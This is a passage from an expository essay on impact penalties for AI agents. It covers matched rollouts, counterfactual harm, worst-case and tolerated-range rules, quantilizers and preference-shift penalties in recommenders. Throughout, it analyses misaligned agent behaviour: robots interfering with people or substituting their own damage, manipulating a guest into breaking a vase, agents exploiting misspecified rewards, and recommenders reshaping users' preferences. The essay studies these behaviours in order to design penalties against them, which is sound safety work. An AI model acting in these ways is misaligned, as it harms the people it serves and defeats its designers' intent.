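The replays were as wrong as the model that produced them, but they expressed its error as claims about particular patients, which a doctor could check. A host could check an impact penalty in the same way, by looking at the evenings when, according to the simulator, the robot had an impact.

### A visitor with several options

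A single threshold is enough when the vase either breaks or doesn't. A person usually has more than two options, and the Gumbel-max method handles any number of them. The simulator gives each option j the score

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability in the human model and gⱼ is a separate random number for each option. The simulated person takes the option with the highest score. To get gⱼ, the simulator draws u between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u), which gives a number from the Gumbel distribution. With noise of this kind, the person takes each option with exactly the probability pⱼ.

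The simulator matches two rollouts by changing the probabilities while using the same random noise in both. For example, the robot might leave a chair in the open part of the room, making the visitor more likely to walk close to the vase.

| Visitor's option | Probability, robot idle | Probability, chair in the way | Tonight's noise | Score, robot idle | Score, chair in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
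| Walks well clear of the vase | 70% | 50% | 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.39 |
| Walks close to the vase | 20% | 40% | 1.2 | −0.41 | 0.28 |
| Stays by the door | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | −1.80 | −1.80 |

The visitor walks well clear of the vase when the robot is idle. With the same noise but the chair in her way, she walks close to the vase, so this change counts as an effect of the chair. On an evening with different noise, she might have walked clear of the vase in both rollouts.

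Oberst and Sontag prove that the method has counterfactual stability, meaning that a person who took one option will switch to another only if the second has become more likely relative to the first. In the example, the chair doubles only the probability of walking close to the vase, so a visitor who would have walked close to the vase without the chair still does so when it is there.

The method comes from models of how people choose between discrete options, such as products. In those models, an option's appeal has a fixed part and a random part, and the person takes whichever option appeals most. In a human model, the noise therefore represents the random part of each option's appeal to the visitor that evening.

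A language model that plays the visitor also makes random choices, one token at a time. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied the Gumbel-max method to such choices. They store the state of the random-number generator for every token, which takes very little memory. If they reused only the original seed, the same random numbers could go to different tokens, because the two runs may start from texts of different lengths. They tested two small models on 2,000 prompts, changing one token in the middle of each answer. Reusing the random numbers kept the rest of the answer closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

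*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) covers texts whose sampling noise was not recorded. The method randomly draws noise values from those that would have made the model produce the text, then replays them in an altered model. A designer could do the same with a recording of a real guest, using a model of human behaviour. The inferred noise would depend on that model, though, and if the model were poor, the noise would wrongly include a deliberate habit of the guest.

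### Which evenings belong together

Critics of matched rollouts can object that no data show which evenings with the robot's action to pair with which evenings without it. If 10% of vases break when the robot acts and 10% break when it doesn't, then under Kallus's bounds the share of all vases that break only because it acts could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The action must save an equal share, so it may change the outcome on anywhere from zero to 20% of evenings.

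Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which could be four seats in the host's living room. The visitor takes them with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% if the robot is idle, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% if it acts. A simulator can divide the line from 0 to 1 into a stretch for each seat, as long as that seat's probability, and draw a point at random. Suppose the visitor took the second seat while the robot was idle, so the point lay between 0.25 and 0.5. If the stretches follow the order of the seats, the same point gives her the third seat when the robot acts. If the last two stretches swap places, it gives her the fourth, although the probability of each seat is the same in both orders.

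Counterfactual stability rules out the first answer, because the third seat has become less likely while the second has not. But nobody can test whether the stability assumption is true. Ravfogel and colleagues say they chose Gumbel noise partly because researchers have long used it to study decision-making. Chatzi and colleagues report an argument by Haugh and Singal that stability suits only some applications and can permit answers it was meant to exclude.

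This choice can change the penalty a great deal. In the example with the chair, the frequencies mean that the visitor must choose differently in the two rollouts on at least 20% of evenings and could do so on as many as 80%. The visitor chooses differently on 56% of evenings with independent noise and on about 22% with the Gumbel-max method, which is close to the minimum.

If applied carelessly, the method would again fail to penalise substitution. Suppose the designer models only whether the vase ends up whole or broken, leaving out the visitor and the robot's movements. Each outcome is then as likely with the substituting robot as with an idle one. Counterfactual stability therefore requires the same outcome in both rollouts every evening, and the penalty falls from 0.18 to zero.

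The best reply to the objection is that the designer knows more than the final frequencies. She built the robot, so she knows that its random choice of evenings has nothing to do with the visitor's stumbling. A simulator with separate noise terms for the two gives a penalty of 0.18. For some actions the pairing makes no difference. When the robot blocks the visitor, the vase never breaks, so the penalty is 0.1 however the evenings are paired. The uncertainty is greatest where the robot influences someone's choice without determining it, as with the chair.

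A cautious designer could also assume the worst pairing that fits the frequencies. Substitution would then get a penalty of 0.2, twice the penalty for blocking. But a robot that hums without affecting the visitor would also get 0.2, because it produces the same frequencies as the substituting robot. To treat the two differently, the designer again has to know how each action works.

### Rollouts that fall out of step

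Even with the right model, small changes can break the matching. Suppose the robot has to cross the hall to do its task, which delays the visitor by half a second. If the simulator assigns random numbers to events in order, every later event may now get a number that would have gone to a different event. The visitor's accidents in the two rollouts become practically independent, so crossing the hall gets a penalty of 0.18 even though it doesn't make an accident more likely.

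This brings the interference incentive back in a new form. If the robot crosses the hall and then blocks the visitor, its penalty falls to 0.1. The formal test doesn't detect this because it removes the task reward, and a robot without a task can stay still and incur zero penalty. The robot gains by keeping the visitor out only when its task requires it to act.

Part of this is a bookkeeping error that the designer can correct by giving each event its own random number, labelled by person, occasion and type of event. The visitor's third walk past the vase then always uses the same number. Chatzi and her co-authors do something similar by storing the state of the random number generator for each token.

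Matching the noise correctly doesn't help when later events really do depend on small details. Chatzi and her co-authors had a model write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, who has lost her crew and family by the end. They then changed her name to Maeve and generated the story again with the same noise. The new story matched the old one at first but ended with the captain happily reunited with a lost love.

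Ravfogel and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a larger test. They edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, then replayed the noise behind 500 continuations of random Wikipedia openings, few of which would have anything to do with the museum. The new texts still differed from the originals by 10% to 15% in edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. This edit was among the most precise they tried. They attribute the differences to slight changes in token choice that build up quickly. A simulated guest who talks all evening produces thousands of tokens, and a change in any of them could send her towards the vase.

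A designer can avoid much of this by matching only some of the chance events. The rollouts might share the same visitor, mood and choice about wine, while the designer averages over small details of timing and movement. The visitor in the earlier example drinks wine on one evening in five and has accidents on half of those evenings and no others. Suppose the visitor has decided about the wine before the robot crosses the hall.

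| What the rollouts share | Robot crosses the hall | Robot blocks the visitor | Robot blocks the visitor and breaks the vase itself on 10% of evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting situation | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Whether the visitor drinks wine | 0 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Every chance event, until they fall out of step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The first two rows compare frequencies, and the third compares individual vases. There, crossing the hall leaves the two vases with independent 50% risks on evenings with wine, so they differ on half of those evenings, or 10% of all evenings. Sharing only the wine removes this false penalty and still detects most of the substitution.

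The second row is the same as the comparison within subgroups of evenings, and it has the same weakness, because a robot that can see the wine can copy the accident rate within each group. Matching rollouts and comparing frequencies are therefore two ends of one scale. The designer chooses a point on that scale by deciding which chance events belong to the evening itself and which are details.

### Repeating an action or repeating a disposition

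The designer also has to decide what it means for a person to behave "the same" in both rollouts. If the robot moves the table and the simulator repeats the visitor's exact steps, she may walk into it, whereas a real visitor would see the table and walk around it. The designer should therefore keep her disposition the same in both rollouts, such as a tendency to hurry or to take care, and let her steps differ.

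*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how replaying choices can go wrong. A language model playing a text adventure with numbered options meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The Gumbel-max method makes the token "2" more likely in the jungle because the model chose it in the woods, so it predicts that the model would face the lion even though its actual choice was cautious.

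Their remedy adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. The method infers the noise behind the meaning, predicts the meaning in the new situation, and then picks among the actions that fit it in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. Averaged over all values of the noise, each action keeps its correct probability. The designer needs only samples of the model's output, not access to its inner workings.

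In tests on a game about social decisions, short biographies and Reddit comments, this method preserved the meaning of the original behaviour better than replaying tokens did. The method was designed to preserve meaning, so the tests don't show that a real person would have behaved as predicted. It also depends on categories, which Pona and colleagues let an expert define or another language model find. They warn that the categories can be too coarse or too fine. If the only categories were "careful" and "careless", the method would predict that a visitor who is careful because she knows the vase is valuable would be just as careful with a cheap one.

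### When people react to the robot

A visitor with a fixed disposition may still act differently because of something the robot did. Suppose the robot moves an armchair while cleaning and uncovers a windowsill. The visitor puts the vase there, where it breaks on 15% of evenings instead of 10%. The designer has to decide whether to count the visitor's choice as part of the robot's impact.

If the baseline is an evening with the armchair in its old place, the visitor's choice to move the vase counts towards the robot's penalty. With matched accidents, the robot gets a penalty of 0.05 for the extra breakages, which it can avoid by putting the vase back on the table whenever the visitor moves it. Researchers on side effects call an agent "clingy" if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. In the worst case, a clingy agent would try to stop people from making any choices that it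 might have influenced.

A common reply is that this worst case is unlikely, because stopping people from acting is also a large change from the baseline. The vase example partly supports this, since the robot's penalty for keeping the visitor out would be 0.1, twice its penalty for letting the visitor use the windowsill. But the damage rule doesn't penalise putting the vase back, so the robot would have some reason to undo people's choices, though none to shut them out. The incentive to interfere can be much stronger after a large success. If the robot puts out a kitchen fire that would have burnt down the house, every dinner the family has there afterwards is a departure from the baseline.

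The designer can instead leave reactions out of the penalty. One method runs two rollouts for each of the robot's actions, one with the action and one without. In both, the simulated visitor responds only to the robot's earlier actions. The visitor therefore does not respond to the moved armchair in either rollout when the method assesses that move, and responds to it in both when the method assesses any later action. The visitor's choice of the windowsill never appears as a difference between the rollouts, so the robot has no reason to reverse it.

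But this gives the robot a way to do damage through other people. It could remark that the vase would look lovely on the windowsill, next to the open window, and nothing the visitor then did would add to the penalty. A threat that made the visitor smash the vase would also go unpenalised. A designer who wanted to penalise the threat but not the armchair would need a rule for acceptable influence, and it is hard to see how to write one without value judgements.

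Which error is worse depends on how good the AI is at influencing people. A cleaning robot that can't talk has few ways to manipulate a guest, so leaving the guest's reactions out of the penalty does little harm and respects the guest's choices. If the AI is persuasive, leaving reactions out would remove the penalty from its easiest way of causing damage, so counting the predicted reactions seems safer.

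### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Matched rollouts are close to an account of harm that is widely held in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues base their measure of harm on this account. Let u be the value of the actual outcome for that person, and u* its value if the agent had taken a default action instead. Then

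harm = E[max(0, u* − u)]

benefit = E[max(0, u − u*)]

They prove that the benefit minus the harm equals the difference in expected value between the action and the default. For the substituting robot, the benefit and the harm are both 0.09. Comparing frequencies gives their difference, zero, while the matched damage rule gives their sum, 0.18.

The default can be something other than inaction. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice when judging a negligent decision. If the default is inaction, a robot that watches a vase fall does no harm, because it only fails to provide a benefit.

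In their medical example, both treatments raise the survival rate from 50% to 80%. The first has a benefit of 0.3 and does no harm, while the second, which kills every patient it doesn't cure, has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1.

We couldn't tell the two treatments apart from a trial that recorded only who survived, and the harm from either could be anything from zero to 0.2. Assuming counterfactual stability doesn't help, because with only two outcomes it implies that a treatment that raises the survival rate never kills anyone who would have lived. The Gumbel-max method, applied directly to survival, would therefore give zero harm for both treatments. Doctors can do better because they can often find out whether a patient died of the disease or of the drug.

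Richens and colleagues also applied their measure to choosing drug doses, using a model fitted to data from a randomised trial. Choosing doses by their average effect led to unnecessarily harmful ones, while their method found doses that were significantly less harmful and just as effective. This shows that the measure can change a practical decision. It doesn't show that fewer real patients would be harmed, because the harm was calculated from an assumed causal model. Richens and colleagues also prove that algorithms without counterfactual reasoning will inevitably choose harmful policies after certain changes in their environment.

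Critics who count only effects on whole populations can point out that every host faces a 10% risk of a broken vase, whether her robot stays idle or replaces the visitor's breakages with its own. A host choosing beforehand, with only the vase in mind, would have no reason to prefer either. A supporter of counterfactual harm would answer that, for nine hosts in a hundred, the robot will break a vase that the visitor would have left whole. The two sides can agree on all the frequencies and still disagree about whether those nine hosts have a complaint.

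A designer can use matched rollouts without settling this. To discourage substitution, she needs a penalty that is higher for a robot that breaks vases itself than for one that stands by. A reasonable causal model gives her such a penalty even if it is wrong about what would have happened on particular evenings. The pairing has to be right only if someone wants to use the penalty to decide which hosts the robot's owner should compensate.

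## Averages, worst cases and tolerated ranges

A designer who simulates an evening a thousand times with and without a robot's action gets a thousand differences, which she has to turn into one penalty. If she averages them, a small loss to each of many people counts the same as a large loss to one. She could instead use the largest loss or the mean of the worst few per cent, or set the penalty to zero as long as the outcome is normal for people.

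### Ten small losses or one large one

Suppose a robot serves ten hosts, and a host's loss is how much worse off she ends up than in the baseline. The robot can cause either a loss of 1 for every host or a loss of 10 for a single host.

| Rule | Ten hosts lose 1 each | One host loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 10 |
| Mean of the worst-off fifth | 1 | 5 |
| Mean of whatever exceeds a tolerated loss of 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

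A designer who wants the least total harm should use the mean if the numbers already reflect how much each loss matters. A designer who thinks nobody should bear a heavy loss for other people's convenience has a reason to prefer another rule.

The result can also depend on whether the designer averages over evenings before or after she finds the worst-off host. Suppose the robot picks one of ten hosts at random each evening and causes that host a loss of 10. If she averages each host's losses over many evenings first, the worst-off host loses 1 per evening. If she finds the largest loss on each evening and then averages, she gets 10. Both methods give a high figure for a robot that keeps harming the same host, but only the second does so for a robot that spreads large harms across hosts.

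For a single vase, the worst case is too crude to guide the robot. If an action changes whether the vase breaks on a share p of evenings, the mean penalty with matched rollouts is p, but the worst-case penalty is 1 for any p above zero. A robot that crosses the hall with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident would get the same penalty as one that smashes the vase. The worst-case penalty would also tend to rise with the number of rollouts the designer runs, because a one-in-a-thousand accident shows up in about 1% of sets of ten rollouts and 63% of sets of a thousand.

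The mean of the worst 5% is steadier. For the vase it equals p/0.05, capped at 1, so crossing the hall gets a penalty of only 0.02. But blocking the visitor, which changes the outcome on 10% of evenings, gets the full penalty of 1, the same as smashing the vase every evening. This rule is more useful when losses differ a lot in size, such as a broken saucer and a house fire.

None of these rules corrects a badly chosen comparison. If the designer compares independent evenings instead of matched ones, the two vases differ on 18% of evenings when the robot does nothing and on 10% when it blocks the visitor. The mean of the worst 20% is then 0.9 for doing nothing and 0.5 for blocking, so the robot again gets a lower penalty by blocking the visitor.

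*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) describes a robot that can use rules of this kind when learning to grasp objects. For each action, the robot predicts a list of quantiles for the total reward that could follow. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that the reward falls below one time in ten. A scoring function turns the list into a single number, and the robot picks the action with the highest score. Averaging only the lowest quantiles would give the mean of the worst few per cent, and the same method would work for predicted impacts.

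### Including other people's prospects in the reward

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) wrote several of these rules into an agent's reward. Their agent first does its task alone, and then other agents act in the resulting world. The first agent doesn't know how much reward the others can expect from each state s, so it uses a finite set of candidate value functions V(s), each with a probability P(V).

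When the agent finishes in state s′, its reward for the last step is

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′)

where r₁ is its ordinary reward, γ is the discount, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight it gives to itself and to others. The versions differ in F, with s₀ as the state in which the agent started.

| Version | F(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s′) |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0 |
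| No negative change | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |

An example with ten people, each with a probability of 1/10 and a starting value of 0, shows how they differ.

| Outcome | Expected value | Worst case | No negative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| One person loses 10 | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| One person loses 10 and nine gain 2 each | 0.8 | −10 | −1 |

The expected-value version would reward the agent for the last outcome, because the nine gains add up to more than the loss. The no-negative-change version ignores the gains, so it is the closest of the three to an impact penalty. It uses the starting state as its baseline, which usually encourages interference, but not here, because nobody else acts until the agent has finished.

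Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compare three versions using an example in which several agents want to play with a doll. Each agent comes in through its own entrance and loses 1 point per step, so its score depends on where the previous agent left the doll. With the expected-value version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it places the doll to minimise the distance for whoever is furthest away. With the no-negative-change version, it puts the doll back where it was, because any move would make one of the agents worse off.

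Caring about other people's prospects can lead to interference. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points each time someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the owner's losses a weight of 1, it takes the longer path. If it gives them a weight of 10, it spends 50 points building a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. Like the robot in the doorway, the fence prevents harm that someone else would have done.

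Naiff and Goel give the more serious example of an AI restraining a person who, according to its model, might commit a crime. They suggest that an agent should avoid actions with a large impact and a small or very uncertain value, which would rule out both restraining this person and blocking the visitor to save a cheap vase. But this rule requires measuring impact and value separately, and the expected-value version merges them into one number.

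The main experiments in *Be Considerate* use a grid world modelled on Minecraft, in which two agents each have to enter a factory and make a box, but there is only one key. When both act at once and the first ignores the second, the first leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and raise the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent use the key first would lower the first agent's score by another 8 points and raise the second's by another 8, so the first agent does this once α₂ is above 1.

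These results show that giving even a little weight to others can prevent a large harm. The second agent followed a fixed policy, so the results are little guide to a spread of human behaviour. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also leave open where a realistic distribution over value functions would come from, and how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. They note that an agent might put off finishing its task to avoid a bad final score, but prove that this can't happen if every step has a cost, there is no discounting, and some policy is sure to finish from any state.

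A penalty that ignores gains also gives an agent no reason to help anyone. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a grid world where the agent has to smash a vat to free a person trapped inside. On a level where the vat was off the agent's shortest route, agents with only a side-effect penalty left the vat intact and the person trapped. Adding a reward for empathy raised the rescue rate to 99.8%. Agents with both terms still left 99.2% of vats intact on a simple level with nobody trapped, so they rarely smashed vats needlessly. The trapped person never moves, so the agents had no human behaviour to predict.

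### Whose loss is the worst?

In *Be Considerate*, each candidate value function can stand for a different person or for a different guess about the same person. The choice doesn't affect the expected value, but it changes what planning for the worst case does. The agent protects whoever is worst off if the functions stand for different people, but if they stand for guesses about one person, it allows for its uncertainty by acting as if the most pessimistic guess were true.

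The worst-case version measures how well off people end up, but not how much the agent has changed their lives. If one person will have a value of −50 whatever the agent does, the minimum is already −50, so the agent could reduce everyone else from 0 to −50 without lowering its score.

An impact penalty should therefore use the largest loss relative to the baseline. Naiff and Goel suggest such a rule, which counts an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. If d_A and d_B are the impacts according to persons A and B, the combined impact is max(d_A, d_B). They expect people to disagree less about whether something has a large impact than about whether it is good. An invasion, for example, is a major event both to those who want it and to those who don't.

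Their rule lets the most sensitive person determine the penalty for everyone. A guest who can't bear to see a chair moved would set it for the whole household. Learned models of humans make this problem worse because training seldom reduces any probability to exactly zero, so the set of people with a positive probability might include someone whose life would be ruined by a moved chair. The designer would have to leave out the least likely people or use the mean of the worst few per cent, and both options require her to choose a cut-off.

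### Ranges that are normal for people

People in a room move chairs, use up the milk and occasionally break things. A penalty with a tolerated range is zero for any outcome that would be normal among people without the robot, and positive for outcomes outside that range.

The main argument for a tolerated range is that a useful robot has to change something. If its effects stay within the variation people already live with, they are unlikely to be catastrophic. The range also removes much of the noise floor, since most evenings with an idle robot fall inside it.

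A limit also makes errors in the measure matter less. Naiff and Goel argue that the measure has to be accurate mainly for impacts below ε, the largest acceptable impact. Above ε, it only has to be good enough to steer the agent back. They add that overestimating an impact is safer than underestimating it, because it makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous.

The main weakness of such a range is that, for a single evening, it either permits damage to the vase or brings back the interference incentive. The vase stays whole on only 90% of evenings with an idle robot. If the range has to cover 95% of those evenings, it must include a broken vase, and the robot can then smash the vase every evening without a penalty. If it has to cover only 90%, it can leave out the broken vase, but the robot then receives a penalty whenever the visitor accidentally breaks it, and can avoid this by keeping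 the visitor out.

A designer can do better by applying the range to a longer period. If the robot is idle, between 5 and 16 vases are broken in 100 evenings about 96% of the time. A robot that smashed the vase every evening would be far outside this range. But it could wait to see how many vases the visitor breaks and then bring the total up to 16, adding about six on average. Over 1,000 evenings the range is roughly 81 to 119, which leaves room for about 19 extra, or two per hundred evenings. A longer period therefore limits the robot more tightly, but the designer has to wait longer to find out that it has gone too far. However long the period, a robot that replaces the visitor's breakages with its own stays inside the range as often as an idle one.

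This problem is worse for rare and serious harms. Among millions of households, some guests steal and a few start fires. A range wide enough to include everything guests do would include theft and arson, so a robot that stole or started a fire would count as behaving normally. Setting a separate range for each guest would exclude arson from the ranges of careful guests, but only if the designer knew the guests well.

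All of this happens because a range records only whether people ever do something. A rule that also limited how often the robot could do it would close much of the gap.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does this, and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. She meant the rule for cases where the reward leaves out things people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and might cause a crash because its goal includes no penalty for causing one.

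A quantilizer starts from the distribution of actions people would take in its place. It ranks those actions by reward, keeps the top fraction f and draws one at random, with probability proportional to how often people take it. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that f = 1 gives plain imitation. As f shrinks towards zero, the agent's choice narrows to the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

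Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of f, so it divides their probabilities by f to make them add up to one. An action on the boundary may get less than this, and an action below it gets zero. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/f

Now let c(a) be a cost that the reward leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

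Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/f) Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of human behaviour. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/f times that of human behaviour, even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is.

For example, a caretaker who tidies the room might break the vase on 1% of evenings. A robot using a quantilizer with f = 0.1 would then break it on at most 10% of evenings. It reaches that figure if it is rewarded for speed and all the caretaker's accidents happen on the fastest tenth of her evenings. If her accidents are unrelated to speed, the robot also breaks the vase on 1% of evenings. Under a tolerated range that included a broken vase, the robot could break it every evening.

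A quantilizer needs a distribution of human actions. If the human model gives only the most probable action, the top tenth is that same action, and the robot can only copy it. If the model gives an average of several actions, the robot may copy something no person would do, such as walking into the table. The distribution also has to describe what a person would do in the robot's place, whereas an inaction baseline describes what would happen if the robot did nothing.

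The bound assumes, among other things, that the hidden effects are all costs. If people's actions also have hidden benefits, these may offset the damage and make the average look harmless, but a quantilizer might keep the damage and lose the benefits. Carey extends the guarantee to this case. If hidden benefits are worth at most b per action and people's hidden effects average no worse than −k, the quantilizer's hidden effects average no worse than −k/f − b(1 − f)/f. With f = 0.1, this is −10k − 9b, which is a weak guarantee if b is large.

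Another condition is that the robot draws only once. If it makes ten separate draws in an evening with f = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely as it is among people. To keep the factor at 2, the designer has to rank whole evenings of actions instead of single actions.

The distribution also has to match the caretaker's real behaviour. If a learned model makes the kind of error that Cohen and colleagues warned about, and gives a 1% chance to the caretaker smashing the vase on purpose, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 could smash it on 10% of evenings.

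Taylor proved, and Carey restates, that no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer when hidden harms have no upper limit but hidden benefits do. Carey shows that quantilizers lose this advantage in other cases. If hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure reward-seeking has the better guarantee. If neither is limited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

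Carey also tested quantilizers using recordings of people playing three games, giving each agent a reward that differed from the real goal. In one game, the agent had to make a one-legged figure hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In another, it had to drive a car out of a valley quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only on the reward exploited it and did badly at the real goal. The quantilizers did better than these agents in all three games.

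The quantilizer with f = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but larger fractions brought little improvement there. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the agents learned from a limited number of recordings and only approximated the distribution they were meant to follow. In a comment thread in the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

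### A penalty tested on simulated users of a recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues combine most of these elements in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, where they penalise a recommender for shifting users' preferences away from a simulated baseline.

The study represents each item, and each user's preferences, as a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. A neural network takes the content a user has seen and the user's past choices as input, and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. An assumed choice rule converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices likely. Rollouts from the trained model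 then predict the effect of a new recommender.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, which they call "safe shifts". One is the user's initial preferences, a starting-state baseline. The other is how the user's preferences would have changed with a recommender that shows random content. They would ideally use a person who could see all content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person. They accept that the two baselines don't cover every harmless change, so the method will sometimes penalize a harmless recommender.

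The distance from a baseline is the user's engagement with the recommended items under their actual preferences, minus the engagement they would have had with the same items under the baseline preferences. If a recommender has shifted a user's preferences from 130 degrees to 270 degrees, an item at 270 degrees has an engagement of 1. Under the user's original preferences, its engagement would have been cos 140°, or −0.77, so the distance is 1.77.

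Write r for actual engagement, r₀ for engagement under the initial preferences and rₙ for engagement under the preferences that random content would have produced. If each distance has a weight of one third, the penalised reward is

r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ)

so the recommender does best by choosing items that suit the user's actual preferences and both sets of baseline preferences. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight.

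Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored recommenders with full access to how the simulated users really changed. The short-sighted recommenders in the table maximised only the next reward, while the long-term ones planned ahead.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Under initial preferences | Under random-content preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
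| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards preferences that made their choices easy to predict. Its content was slightly worse than neutral when judged by what users would otherwise have liked. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% but kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is weak evidence by itself, because they were trained to maximise it. Plots of users' preferences are better evidence, and they show far less clustering around one point with the penalty.

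The researchers then trained recommenders using only the learned model, as a real company would have to. Scored on how the users actually changed, the long-term recommender reached a sum of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model predicted 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the recommender without the penalty was more than twice the real score. A designer who required an estimated score of at least 7 would have approved a recommender whose real score was less than half of that.

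All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would do better by changing people's preferences. Half of the training data came from a recommender that showed nearly random content most of the time, so the model was trained on many users in conditions close to the baseline. A commercial platform may have few such records. Carroll and colleagues expect real users to change in more complicated ways, which would take more, and more varied, data to learn.

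The penalty averages the distances over users, so it can't distinguish a slight effect on everyone from a drastic effect on a few. Suppose each user sees items that match their current preferences exactly. A recommender that turns every user's preferences by 37 degrees then has an average distance of 1 − cos 37°, or about 0.2. One that turns a tenth of users to the opposite side of the circle and leaves the rest alone has a distance of 2 for each user it turns, and its average is also 0.2. The mean over the worst-off tenth of users would be about 0.2 for the first recommender and 2 for the second.

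Averaging also makes this penalty create its own incentive to interfere. The study uses each user's inferred initial preferences on both sides of the comparison but simulates later changes separately. Suppose a user shown random content is equally likely to drift 50 degrees left or right. A recommender that lets the user drift in the same way, and then shows matching items, has an actual engagement of 1. Its engagement under the baseline preferences is 1 when the two drifts agree and cos 100°, or −0.17, when they don't. The average is 0.41, so the distance is 0.59. A recommender that holds the user at the starting point has a smaller distance of 1 − cos 50°, or 0.36.

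The recommender can therefore lower its penalty by preventing a change that would have happened anyway, just as the robot can by keeping the visitor out. Using the same chance events for both drifts would reduce the first distance to zero and remove the incentive, but the model would then have to represent what makes a particular user drift one way or the other.
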